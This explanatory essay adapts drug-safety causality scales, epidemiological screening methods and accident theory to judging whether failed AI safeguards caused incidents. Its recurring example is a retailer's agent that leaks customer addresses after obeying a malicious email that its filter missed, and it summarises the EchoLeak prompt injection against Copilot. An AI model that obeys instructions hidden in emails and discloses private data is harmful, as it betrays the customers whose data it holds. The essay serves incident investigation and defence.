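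The researchers then adjusted the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and agreement rose to 72 of the 100 cases. No single temperature worked better than the others overall. They chose a temperature for each case using a measure that included the human assessors' own answers, so the 72% doesn't show how the model would do on a report that nobody had assessed.

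Lopez and colleagues divided the work among four AI agents. One searched the medical literature, one checked the drug's label, one decided whether a doctor could observe the event, and one weighed the clinical evidence. On 1,562 drug–event pairs, the Naranjo categories matched the expert standard 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. A junior assessor read the agents' output and assigned the scores, and a junior assessor had also written the first draft of the expert standard, which a senior expert then reviewed, so some of the agreement may reflect a common human approach to scoring. A single report also supplied 371 of the pairs, almost a quarter.

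Lopez and colleagues found a kappa of 0.27 on the question about other possible causes. GPT-5.2's kappa was 0.18, so language models seem to have trouble with the same question as people.

Language models do better when the task is to choose a suspect. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, asked models to name the drug most likely to be responsible in 50 reports, each listing between 2 and 11 drugs. In the 45 reports that experts could judge, the models chose one of the experts' main suspects 87% to 92% of the time. Pharmacy students did so 87% of the time, and the labels in the original reports matched 78% of the time. The scoring was generous, because the experts had named two or more main suspects in 28 of the 45 reports, and any of them counted as correct.

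Picking a suspect from a list is also easier than judging how strong the evidence is. A model might help the retailer's engineers decide which safeguard to examine first, even if nobody should rely on it for the final category. Newer models outperform all the ones in these studies and would probably score higher.

Higher scores may not be enough to persuade the intended users. Ball and colleagues describe how FDA reviewers accepted software that finds duplicate reports but remained sceptical of software that judges causes. Reviewers can check a suspected duplicate by reading the two reports side by side, but they have no equally simple way to check a judgement about cause, partly because nobody has fully documented how experts make one.

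### Agreement about AI failures

Causality scales are used to judge whether a drug caused harm. Some drug-safety researchers also study whether someone could have avoided the harm, which is closer to the question about safeguards. *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* compared two scales for judging avoidability on 44 drug-reaction pairs. The median kappa was 0.67 for LAAT and 0.36 for the modified Hallas tool.

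The difference was much smaller in *Avoidability of drug-induced liver injury (DILI) in an elderly hospital cohort* (0.61 against 0.53), with wide margins of error. The assessors' training mattered there too. Using LAAT, clinical pharmacologists gave identical verdicts in 85% of cases and general physicians in 78%. These figures are similar to those for causality, so asking about prevention doesn't seem to make agreement much harder or easier.

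For AI incidents, it would be natural to measure agreement on Pittaras and McGregor's "known" and "potential" labels. Two annotators who split their labels about evenly between the two, as Pittaras and McGregor's experts did, would agree about half the time by chance. If they agreed on 75% of labels, kappa would be about 0.5. A high kappa would show that annotators read news reports the same way, but they could still be wrong about the causes they labelled "known", because most of them would be working from the same few articles.

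Researchers who build AI agents have a more direct test, called *failure attribution*, in which a model reads the record of a failed task and identifies what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known benchmark, Who&When, which contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. The model has to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method in the study identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. The study used models from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable.

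The benchmark is relevant to safeguards because it defines a decisive step with a but-for test. But human annotators chose the correct answers by reading the logs, which don't show whether a correction would have rescued the task, so the annotators can get it wrong. In the reruns by Canale and Soulis, more than a quarter of the agents completed the task after repeating their original action, with no correction. A high score on the benchmark means that the model agrees with the annotators, which is the same weakness as in a drug study whose answers come from experts.

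### Planting faults to get known answers

AI investigators could avoid this weakness by deliberately breaking a safeguard in a test system, letting an incident happen, and asking assessors who don't know what was broken to find the cause. Drug-safety researchers can't run the equivalent test because it would mean deliberately harming patients. Software engineers already break parts of their systems on purpose to check whether the systems cope with failures, a practice called *fault injection*. Using it to check a causality scale for safeguards is still a proposal.

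Two studies of AI agents come close to testing whether assessors are right, but neither asked human assessors to infer the cause from a log. Shah built artificial failures with known causes to test a method for dividing responsibility. Wang and colleagues made matched copies of real incidents with one hazard removed, so they knew whether that hazard affected the outcome.

In such a study for the retailer, engineers might create 100 incident files from a test copy of the system, with invented customers. In every file, the filter misses a malicious email and the agent leaks an address. In half of the files, the malicious instruction reached the agent only through that email. In the other half, a second copy reached it through an attachment, so the leak would have happened even if the filter had worked. The engineers confirm this difference by replaying every incident many times with a working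 filter. They then give assessors the kind of log that an outside investigator might receive, without the replay results.

Suppose the assessors agree on a verdict for each file, with these invented results:

| Assessors' verdict on the filter | Leak stops with a working filter | Leak continues |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | 40 | 25 |
| Possible cause | 8 | 15 |
| Unlikely cause | 2 | 10 |

The assessors answered "probable" 65 times, and a working filter would have prevented the leak in 40 of those cases, or 62%. With so few files, the true figure could plausibly be from about 49% to 72%. Though imprecise, this is an estimate of how often "probable" is right, which no drug-safety scale can offer. The assessors could have agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still been wrong in 25 of those 65 cases.

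The 62% would apply only where half of all filter failures are decisive. The assessors said "probable" in 80% of the cases where the filter mattered and in 50% of those where it didn't, and these rates apply more widely. A "probable" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the failure was decisive by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, like a likelihood ratio in the Bayesian method. If only one filter failure in five were decisive in real incidents, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, and "probable" would be right 29% of the time.

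The form's designers could use the same files to improve its scoring. If investigators find a documented weakness about as often when the filter mattered as when it didn't, the question about documented weaknesses should carry no points. The designers would need to set the points using one group of files and test them on another, since points that fit the first group perfectly might do so largely by chance.

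Planted faults would help most with the question assessors disagree on, which is whether the harm would have happened by another route. Nobody may ever learn what else a real attacker had prepared, but in a test the engineers write the attacker's plan. They can include a dozen reserve emails in some files and none in others, then see whether assessors can tell the difference from the log. If they can't, the right answer in real cases will usually be "unknown".

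The results could still overstate how accurate assessors are. Engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and a planted fault is often simpler than a natural one. Assessors who know that someone has broken something will also look harder than they would in an ordinary investigation, so some files should contain leaks that happened with every safeguard working as specified. Some failures are also hard to stage. For example, it takes weeks of false alarms before a reviewer stops reading them.

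A planted fault may also not be the cause of an incident, because the agent might have leaked the address even if the engineer had not weakened the filter. The engineers therefore have to replay each incident with the fault repaired before they treat the fault as the known answer. Because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, that answer will sometimes be a probability. If repairing the filter reduces the leak rate from 80% to 40%, the filter's failure was necessary for at least half of the leaks, and an assessor who answered "possible" may have judged the case quite well.

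## From single incidents to a verdict on the safeguard

Suppose the replays support the assessors' conclusion that the filter's failure caused the leak. The retailer still doesn't know whether to replace the filter, since even a good one misses some emails. Replaying the same email ten thousand times wouldn't show how well the filter handles others.

A collection of incidents can help in judging a safeguard, but only when combined with facts that incident files rarely contain. Ten leaks in a year could be a terrible or an excellent record, depending on how many malicious emails the filter stopped. Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty with vaccines because nobody can count the infections a vaccine prevented.

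### The screening method

If half of the patients in an outbreak are vaccinated, the vaccine can seem useless. But if 90% of the population is vaccinated and the vaccine does nothing, about 90% of the patients should be vaccinated too. The *screening method* turns this comparison into an estimate:

effectiveness = 1 − (share of cases vaccinated / share of cases unvaccinated) × (share of population unvaccinated / share of population vaccinated)

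The screening method became popular after *Estimation of vaccine effectiveness using the screening method* (1993), which illustrated it with measles and whooping cough. Researchers still use it, as in *Social Determinants and Outbreak Dynamics of the 2025 Measles Epidemic in Mexico*. Applying it to AI safeguards is a proposal, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose the retailer receives a million emails a year. The filter scans 90% of them, and the rest arrive through an old contact form that bypasses it. Malicious emails cause 40 leaks, 20 by each route:

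effectiveness = 1 − (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.89

The filter therefore seems to prevent about 89% of the leaks that would otherwise happen. There were 20 leaks per 100,000 unfiltered emails and only 2.2 per 100,000 filtered ones. The total number of emails cancels out, so the retailer needs only the share of emails that were filtered and the share of leaks that came through the filter. If 36 of the 40 leaks (90%) had come through the filter, the two rates would have been equal and the estimate would have been zero.

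This figure can differ from the share of malicious emails that the filter catches. If the filter mostly catches crude attacks that the agent would have refused anyway, it will prevent fewer leaks than its catch rate suggests.

Forty leaks give a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 94%. With only four leaks, two by each route, the interval would run from below zero to 99%. WHO's *COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness estimation using the screening method* (2022) gives the number of cases needed for vaccines. At 90% coverage, 33 cases are enough to measure an effectiveness of 90% to within 10 percentage points, but measuring an effectiveness of 50% that precisely takes 874. A retailer would likewise need a great many leaks to measure the effectiveness of a mediocre filter.

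Epidemiologists originally used the method to check whether the number of vaccinated patients was within the expected range or whether they needed a more rigorous study. This is probably the best way to use it for safeguards too.

### When the riskiest emails go through the filter

The screening method assumes that filtered and unfiltered emails would be equally risky without the filter. The retailer might have good reasons to make them unequal, such as scanning nearly all emails from strangers but fewer from known customers. In this invented example, strangers' emails are ten times as risky:

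| Sender | Filtered emails | Leaks | Unfiltered emails | Leaks | Estimated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 490,000 | 49 | 10,000 | 10 | 90% |
| Known customers | 410,000 | 4 | 90,000 | 9 | 90% |
| Everyone | 900,000 | 53 | 100,000 | 19 | 69% |

The filter prevents 90% of leaks in both groups, but the combined estimate is 69%, because strangers sent more than half of the filtered emails but only a tenth of the unfiltered ones. WHO warns of the same bias when people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, and recommends a separate estimate for each risk group.

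If the retailer filters every email from strangers and none from known customers, it can't estimate the filter's effect separately for each group. It would have 50 leaks from 500,000 filtered emails and 50 from 500,000 unfiltered ones, so the same filter would seem to have no effect. The retailer could make the filtered and unfiltered groups comparable by exempting emails from the filter at random, but this would leak some customers' addresses.

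The bias can also flatter the filter. If attackers discover that the contact form bypasses it, the unfiltered emails become the riskier ones.

Germany's public health institute used the screening method for COVID-19 vaccines from July 2021 to March 2023 and ran into another problem. *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* (Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann, 2024) explains that vaccinated people tested themselves more often, so more of their mild infections were detected. After compulsory testing ended for most people, the estimated protection against mild illness fell sharply. The institute stopped publishing that estimate and concentrated on severe illness, because hospitals tested every patient on admission. The retailer would have the same problem if it logged filtered emails more thoroughly than unfiltered ones and so discovered more of the leaks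 among them.

The German estimates were more useful for following changes, because a bias that stays the same from month to month distorts a trend less than it distorts a single estimate. Among people over 60, the protection from two doses fell steeply once the Omicron variant became dominant. A similar fall for the retailer's filter could be an early sign that attackers had learned to evade it. But the share of emails that the filter scans also has to be fairly stable or measured each month, so the method is a poor choice while the retailer is still introducing the filter.

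### Testing a promised miss rate

If the retailer knows how many malicious emails arrived, it can test the maker's promise directly. Suppose the maker of another filter promises to miss no more than 1%, and the filter misses 5 of 100 known attacks. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability of five or more misses is:

1 − Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.003, summing over *k* = 0 to 4

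A filter that met the promised miss rate would do this badly about 3 times in 1,000, so the retailer has good reason to doubt that this filter meets it. The true miss rate is probably between 1.6% and 11%. Two misses would have been weak evidence, because a filter with a 1% miss rate has a 26% chance of at least two. Five misses would also have been weak evidence against the retailer's original filter, which was promised to miss no more than 3%, because a filter with a 3% miss rate has an 18% chance of at least five.

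The calculation is misleading if the misses are related. Missing five copies of one email is closer to one miss than to five. Whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many is an unsolved problem for AI incidents generally, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

It is also misleading if the retailer tests the promise only because it noticed a bad week. With 100 attacks every week, a filter that performed as promised would still have a 16% chance of missing five or more attacks in at least one week of the year.

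The biggest difficulty is the number of attacks. The same five misses could mean almost anything:

| Attacks | Probability of five or more misses at the promised 1% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |

The retailer can count the emails that its filter blocked, but some of those emails were honest. It won't notice malicious emails that the filter missed but the agent refused to act on, because they caused no harm. Outsiders know even less. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that attackers don't declare their attempts and that failed attacks go unreported. They tried to work out whether AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to the opportunities for harm, but concluded that the evidence could not support an answer for either.

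The retailer could send 100 malicious emails of its own, so that it would know the total, but the result would apply only to attacks like the ones its engineers had thought of.

### Choosing and finding a denominator

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) argues that we can't interpret a count of harms without a count of the opportunities for harm. If reports double, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much.

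A rate can also have several reasonable denominators. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers every output of the model, every clinical decision it informs, and every patient visit in which it is active. Each gives a different rate for the same harms. Suppose four attackers sent the retailer's 100 malicious emails, and three of the attackers got at least one past the filter. The filter missed 5% of the malicious emails and 0.0005% of the year's million emails, but it failed to stop 75% of the attackers. Its maker would probably advertise the 0.0005% figure, while a customer worried about a determined attacker should care more about the 75%.

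An estimate by Mengesha and colleagues of how chatbots respond to American users seeking support about suicide or self-harm shows how much a denominator can matter. Responses that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. Anyone who saw only the number of bad responses would think the chatbots' safeguards had got worse. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. Allowing for that uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

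Even the count of harms may be unreliable. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the news. The monthly numbers were almost unrelated (correlation 0.12). The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while the companies reported at least one collision every month. The comparison is slightly unfair because the database also covers other places and cars under human supervision. Still, someone relying on the database would probably not have noticed if the cars' safeguards had got worse.

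### Comparing reports about different products

Drug regulators rarely know how many patients took a drug. They use *disproportionality statistics*, which compare how often a harm appears in reports about one product and in reports about others. Suppose a regulator collects reports about email filters:

| | Reports of data leaks | Reports of other problems | Leaks as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
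| Filter A | 30 | 170 | 15% |
| All other filters | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is 15% divided by 5%, or 3. Leaks make up three times as large a share of the reports about filter A as of the other reports, which might be a reason to examine that filter first. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that AI incident reports could similarly reveal whether models without certain safeguards appear disproportionately often in cases of harm.

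The ratio does not measure risk. If the maker of filter A fixed most of the filter's other faults, and reports of them fell from 170 to 30, leaks would make up half of all reports about the filter. The ratio would rise from 3 to 10 without any extra leaks. If a scandal about a rival produced 900 more leak reports, filter A's ratio would fall to about 0.4 and hide whatever is wrong with the filter, an effect drug-safety specialists call *masking*.

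*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes two false alarms. Early analyses linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to the nerve disease ALS, but later studies found no increased risk. Other analyses linked the SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. That signal disappeared when researchers compared them with a more suitable group of drugs, and later studies suggested that they may even protect the kidneys. Similarly, an email filter sold mainly to banks could look bad because banks attract more attackers, so it would be fairer to compare it with other filters that banks use.

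Such mistakes are easy to make, because anyone can download the reports and calculate a ratio. In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) describe a rapid increase in published analyses and worry that misinterpreted results cause unjustified alarm. The FDA warns that its reports can't be used to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

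AI companies know most about their own failures but have a strong reason not to publish incident reports. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a company's written records of harm may become evidence against it in court. A company that reported every leak would also look worse than a rival that reported none.

Duplicates can outnumber the real cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for chatbot incidents involving self-harm in the United States, they found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained. The monitor can count one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart. Continued news coverage of a single failure could therefore raise a product's ratio.

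Products also change faster than reports arrive. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days in reports about self-driving cars. Suppose 27 of the 30 leak reports about filter A concern a version that its maker has since replaced. The ratio of 3 would then mostly reflect the old version. The European Commission's reporting form asks for the software version, so a regulator could separate the reports by version, but the current version would have only three leak reports.

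For AI safeguards, disproportionality statistics could at best help a regulator decide what to investigate. They could not establish a miss rate or show that one filter is safer than another.

### How wrong attributions distort the totals

All of these methods work only if someone has judged the individual cases correctly. When the milder Omicron variant spread, many patients entered hospital for other reasons, such as a broken leg, and tested positive on arrival. The German institute counted them as COVID-19 admissions, which made the vaccines seem less effective because vaccination could not have prevented these admissions. The institute later counted only patients admitted because of COVID-19, but this left fewer cases, since many records gave no reason for admission.

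The same thing could happen to the retailer. Suppose that, besides the 40 leaks from malicious emails, there were 60 in which the agent confused two customers with the same name. The filter could not have prevented those, so they split between filtered and unfiltered emails in the same proportion as all traffic, 54 to 6. If assessors mistake a third of them for attacks, the leaks blamed on attacks become 38 filtered and 22 unfiltered, and the filter's estimated effectiveness falls from 89% to 81%. If they mistake all 60 for attacks, it falls to 68%.

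Wrong attributions can also hide a difference between two safeguards. Suppose two filters each missed an email in 100 incidents. A working filter would have prevented the harm in 20 of filter A's incidents and 60 of filter B's. As in the invented study with planted faults, assume that assessors answer "probable cause" in 80% of cases where the filter's failure mattered and 50% of those where it didn't.

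| | Failure really mattered | "Probable" and correct | "Probable" but wrong | Total "probable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 20 | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Filter B | 60 | 48 | 20 | 68 |

Filter B's failures mattered three times as often, but the assessors' totals differ by only about a fifth. If the error rates are known, an investigator can correct for them:

true share = (share rated "probable" − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5)

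For filter A, this gives (0.56 − 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.2, which is right. But the correction magnifies chance variation. With 100 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from zero to about 53% for filter A and from 27% to 90% for filter B.

With 1,000 incidents for each filter, the intervals would narrow to about 10% to 30% and 50% to 70%, provided that the assessors make mistakes at the same rate for both. If they blame filter B more readily because they have read that it is unreliable, extra incidents will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

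## The objection that incidents have no single cause

In all the methods described so far, an investigator picks one safeguard and judges whether its failure caused the harm. Many safety researchers would object that accidents come from many conditions acting together, so singling out one gives a false picture of what happened and often leads to the wrong repair.

### The case against looking for one cause

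The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences, such as alarms, trained operators and procedures, to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move around, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up.

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gives two sources of holes. *Active failures* are mistakes and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that result from earlier decisions by designers and managers. Nearly all harmful events involve both. An employee at the retailer who releases a flagged email without reading it commits an active failure. The decision to send one employee 400 alerts a shift creates a latent condition, which will remain after the retailer disciplines the employee.

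In *The Field Guide*, Dekker (2017) argues that accidents have no root or primary cause because they result from several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient".

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the choice of a root cause is arbitrary because an investigator can always trace the causes one step further back. The "root" is the point where the investigator stopped. Investigators looking for a culprit tend to stop when they find a suitable one.

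Leveson's example is an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The entry instead selected Romeo, a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the pilot came to select the wrong beacon. They include a skipped check, a chart and a computer that used different codes for the same beacon, poor training by the airline, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each one fully explains the sequence of events, and Leveson thinks preventing similar accidents requires identifying all of them.

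Some accidents happen even though the safeguards work as designed. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. They were warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and the gas it produced raised the pressure. An automatic protection system then closed the route to the flare, which disposes of waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), none of the physical safety controls failed before the vessels themselves gave way.

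Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control rather than of failure. Investigators should ask why nobody, from the plant's designers to the government's inspectors, kept the system within safe limits. At Moerdijk, the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, but nobody had retested it with ethylbenzene. Similar incidents had happened at other Shell plants.

Looking for a root cause can go wrong in practice, as a hospital case shows. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the staff's double check had failed. The hospital responded with a training programme, better documentation, a poster and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens. A year later, a different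 surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had selected it.

Peerally and colleagues object to the name "root cause analysis" because it implies that an incident has a single root cause. They also report that investigators often stop at a cause that suits everyone involved, leave out causes that the hospital can't fix, and recommend weak remedies such as reminders. Estimates of the share of recommendations that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.

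The lens case is at least as much an argument against weak repairs as against naming causes. The investigators named the second lens as one of two causes, but none of the measures that Peerally and colleagues list would have kept a second lens out of the room.

### Why causes can add up to more than 100%

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease. Each condition in the set is a *component cause*. The same disease can have several sufficient causes, which epidemiologists draw as pies with the component causes as slices.

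*The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's example of household lighting. A lamp needs a bulb, wiring, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a power source. Removing any of the five puts the light out, so each is 100% responsible for the light, and the percentages add up to 500%.

Rothman and Greenland give invented rates for head and neck cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 12 cases for those who smoke and drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 1 for those who do neither. If these differences are causal, people who do both would have had 3 cases instead of 12 had they not smoked, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Had they not drunk alcohol, they would have had 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two percentages add up to 142% because some cancers needed both causes and are counted in each.

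In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics replied that the figure was too high because smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cancers. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because several causes can contribute to the same cancer, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%. The filter's maker would make the same mistake by arguing that, because the agent's obedience caused 75% of the leaks, the filter could have caused no more than 25%.

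Suppose the retailer's engineers replay the malicious email 100 times in each of four conditions:

| | Old agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 80 leaks | 20 leaks |
| Repaired filter | 8 leaks | 2 leaks |

Repairing the filter alone prevents 72 of the 80 leaks, or 90%. Retraining the agent alone prevents 60, or 75%. The total is 165%.

An investigator can avoid counting leaks twice by giving the combination its own category. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights for classes of causal pies, which add up to exactly 100%. A simple version for the retailer would divide the 80 leaks as follows:

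| What the leak required | Leaks | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Both weaknesses | 54 | 80 − 20 − 8 + 2 |
| Only the filter's weakness | 18 | 20 − 2 |
| Only the agent's weakness | 6 | 8 − 2 |
| Neither | 2 | |

This division assumes that neither repair ever causes a leak, and that there were no runs in which either weakness would have been enough. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) shows why the second assumption matters, using an example with two people and two exposures. One person falls ill after either exposure, and the other only after both, so each exposure alone makes half the group ill and the two together make everyone ill. The rates would be the same if there were no interaction and one person were susceptible only to the first exposure and the other only to the second. The 54 is therefore the number of leaks that needed both weaknesses minus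 the number for which either would have been enough.

The component-cause model also weakens Dekker's argument. If every factor was necessary, Dekker has a good reason not to call one of them *the* cause, but removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Repairing one safeguard could therefore have been enough. Rothman and Greenland likewise conclude that some cases of a disease can be prevented without identifying every component cause.

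Dekker's description doesn't fit every incident, though. In the earlier example with two scanners, one for text and one for attachments, either scanner's miss would have been enough to cause the leak, so neither miss was necessary. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains that in the component-cause model, every slice is necessary to its own pie. The two misses belong to different pies, and the attacker completed both pies.

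### How AI researchers record several causes

Ezell and colleagues extend this view of accidents to AI agents. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups and list the records that help identify each. The table applies their groups to the retailer's leak.

| Group | Meaning | In the retailer's leak | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Choices made in developing and designing the agent, including the software around the model | The filter was weak | Filter logs, system documentation, change logs |
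| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in a particular use | An attacker sent the email, and the agent could open every customer's record | User prompts, outside information the agent read, details of its tools |
| Cognitive errors | Observable faults in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted | The agent treated text in an email as an instruction | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

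Reasoning traces, responses and actions can help with all three groups. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two groups. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues test the framework on EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, much as in the retailer's case. They could tell from public information that the surrounding software had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious, or had recognised them and complied anyway. An outside investigator would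 need the logs, the reasoning traces and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

These records can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it kept nothing.

The framework lists possible causes but does not grade them. For EchoLeak, the list includes the missed input, the missed output and the model's compliance, but it does not show which repair would have been enough. Once investigators have such a list, a causality scale could help them judge the items on it.

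Mui and colleagues take a similar view in their proposed case reviews for clinical AI. They suggest *tool-in-loop attribution* instead of choosing between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician. Reviewers trace the case from the patient's circumstances, through the AI's input and output, how the screen presented that output and how the clinician interpreted it, to the resulting care, looking for the points where risk entered or spread. They also examine how the problem was detected and how the hospital responded.

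One of their test cases concerns methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can be dangerous if taken daily instead of weekly. A new patient's records didn't include a schedule, and the bottle was labelled "daily". The AI tool recommended a daily refill. The review traces the danger to both the incomplete records and the tool's failure to recognise the hazard, which is more informative than "the AI made an error". It then lists five corrective actions: an automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug, a step to verify the prescription, a warning about incomplete records, a pharmacist's review and monitoring of similar cases. It doesn't estimate how much each would have helped, so a hospital that could afford only one would have to choose on some other basis.

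Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications in the five test cases. This is weak evidence that others would agree, because the reviewers' initials match those of two of the four people who wrote the proposal. The cases were also constructed examples, each with a clear error. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals have not yet tested the method.

### Does a separate form for each safeguard answer the objection?

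An investigator can assess an incident with several possible causes by filling in a separate form for each one, such as the filter, the agent's refusal training and the missing limit on access. All three can come out as "probable". Naranjo's scale already works this way for patients on several drugs.

Drug safety also has a scale for drugs that cause harm together. In 2007 the pharmacy researchers John Horn, Philip Hansten and Lingtak-Neander Chan proposed the Drug Interaction Probability Scale, which has ten questions modelled on Naranjo's. It covers pairs of drugs in which one, the *precipitant drug*, changes the effect of the other, the *object drug*. If an antibiotic strengthens a blood thinner and the patient bleeds, the antibiotic is the precipitant drug and the blood thinner is the object drug. For dechallenge, the assessor checks whether the bleeding stopped when the patient came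 off the antibiotic but kept taking the blood thinner.

A similar scale would work for layered safeguards, but separate forms work too. Both methods give the wrong result for the two scanners, because repairing only one would not have stopped the leak. The scanners are like two drugs, either of which would have caused the bleeding on its own.

The investigator therefore needs to test groups of repairs. The engineers don't have to try every group, which for ten safeguards would include 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. They can repair everything, confirm that the leak stops, and then undo the repairs one at a time. If the leak returns, they put that repair back. The remaining repairs are enough to prevent the leak, and undoing any one of them would bring it back.

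Suppose the engineers repair both scanners and retrain the agent. If they undo the retraining first, they will find that they need both scanner repairs, but if they undo the scanner repairs first, they will find that the retraining alone is enough. Both answers are correct, so repeating the procedure in a different order is worthwhile. The method assumes that no repair makes leaks more likely, and each step needs many runs.

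Testing groups of repairs deals with causes that interact, but not with an accident like the one at Moerdijk. Suppose an investigator there had filled in the illustrative form for the automatic protection system, comparing it with the same system working as specified. The system was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, not to prevent explosions, so it would have lost 3 points on the first question. It would have lost another 3 on the third, because a system working as specified would have closed the same route. The form would therefore have rated the system an "unlikely" cause, although it trapped the gas. Naranjo's original questions would suit this case better, because the form covers protections that failed to act, and this one acted and made things worse.

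Separate forms can also miss a common cause. Suppose the retailer's manager halved the security team last year, and as a result nobody updated the filter, read its alerts or limited the agent's access. A separate form for each failure would lead to three verdicts and three repairs, but neglect of another safeguard by the remaining staff would cause another leak. Leveson would look for the staffing decision, because causes at that level contribute to many different accidents.

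Leveson's own method of analysing accidents also goes through the system component by component. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the analyst records each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain them, and any mistaken beliefs about the state of the system. An investigator could add the circumstances and mistaken beliefs to each safeguard's form as an unscored explanation, then compare the forms. If "no staff available" appeared on all three, the investigator would easily notice the manager's decision.

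The score and the unscored explanation serve different purposes. *Unraveling Causality* distinguishes between two questions, "what if?" and "why does it happen?" Researchers answer the first by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the second in terms of component causes. A causality scale can help investigators judge what would have happened if the filter had worked, but it can't explain why the filter didn't work. Leveson's objection therefore holds against anyone who treats the score as a complete explanation of the incident, but a narrower claim about what the filter would have prevented can still be true.

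### Dividing the blame into shares

Some people would prefer a percentage for each cause. Applied Clinical Trials' *Reasoning About Individual Drug Causality in a Multifactorial World* (2026) argues that labels such as "possible" don't show whether a drug was the main cause or a minor one. Its example is an older patient with muscle pain who has an untreated thyroid disorder and takes a statin along with another drug that interacts with it. The proposed method would estimate the extra risk from each factor and assign each a share. The interaction receives the largest share, followed by the statin and then the thyroid disorder, so the article concludes that the statin was a substantial but not dominant contributor.

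That conclusion could mislead the patient's doctor. The interaction can't occur without the statin, so stopping it would remove both the statin's own share and the interaction's.

Rothman and Greenland think such divisions have no reasonable basis. They describe a breed of chicken that develops yellow legs if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow legs in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the trait comes from diet. Similarly, a company that runs one agent behind several filters will tend to blame leaks on the filter, while one that runs several agents behind one filter will tend to blame the agent.

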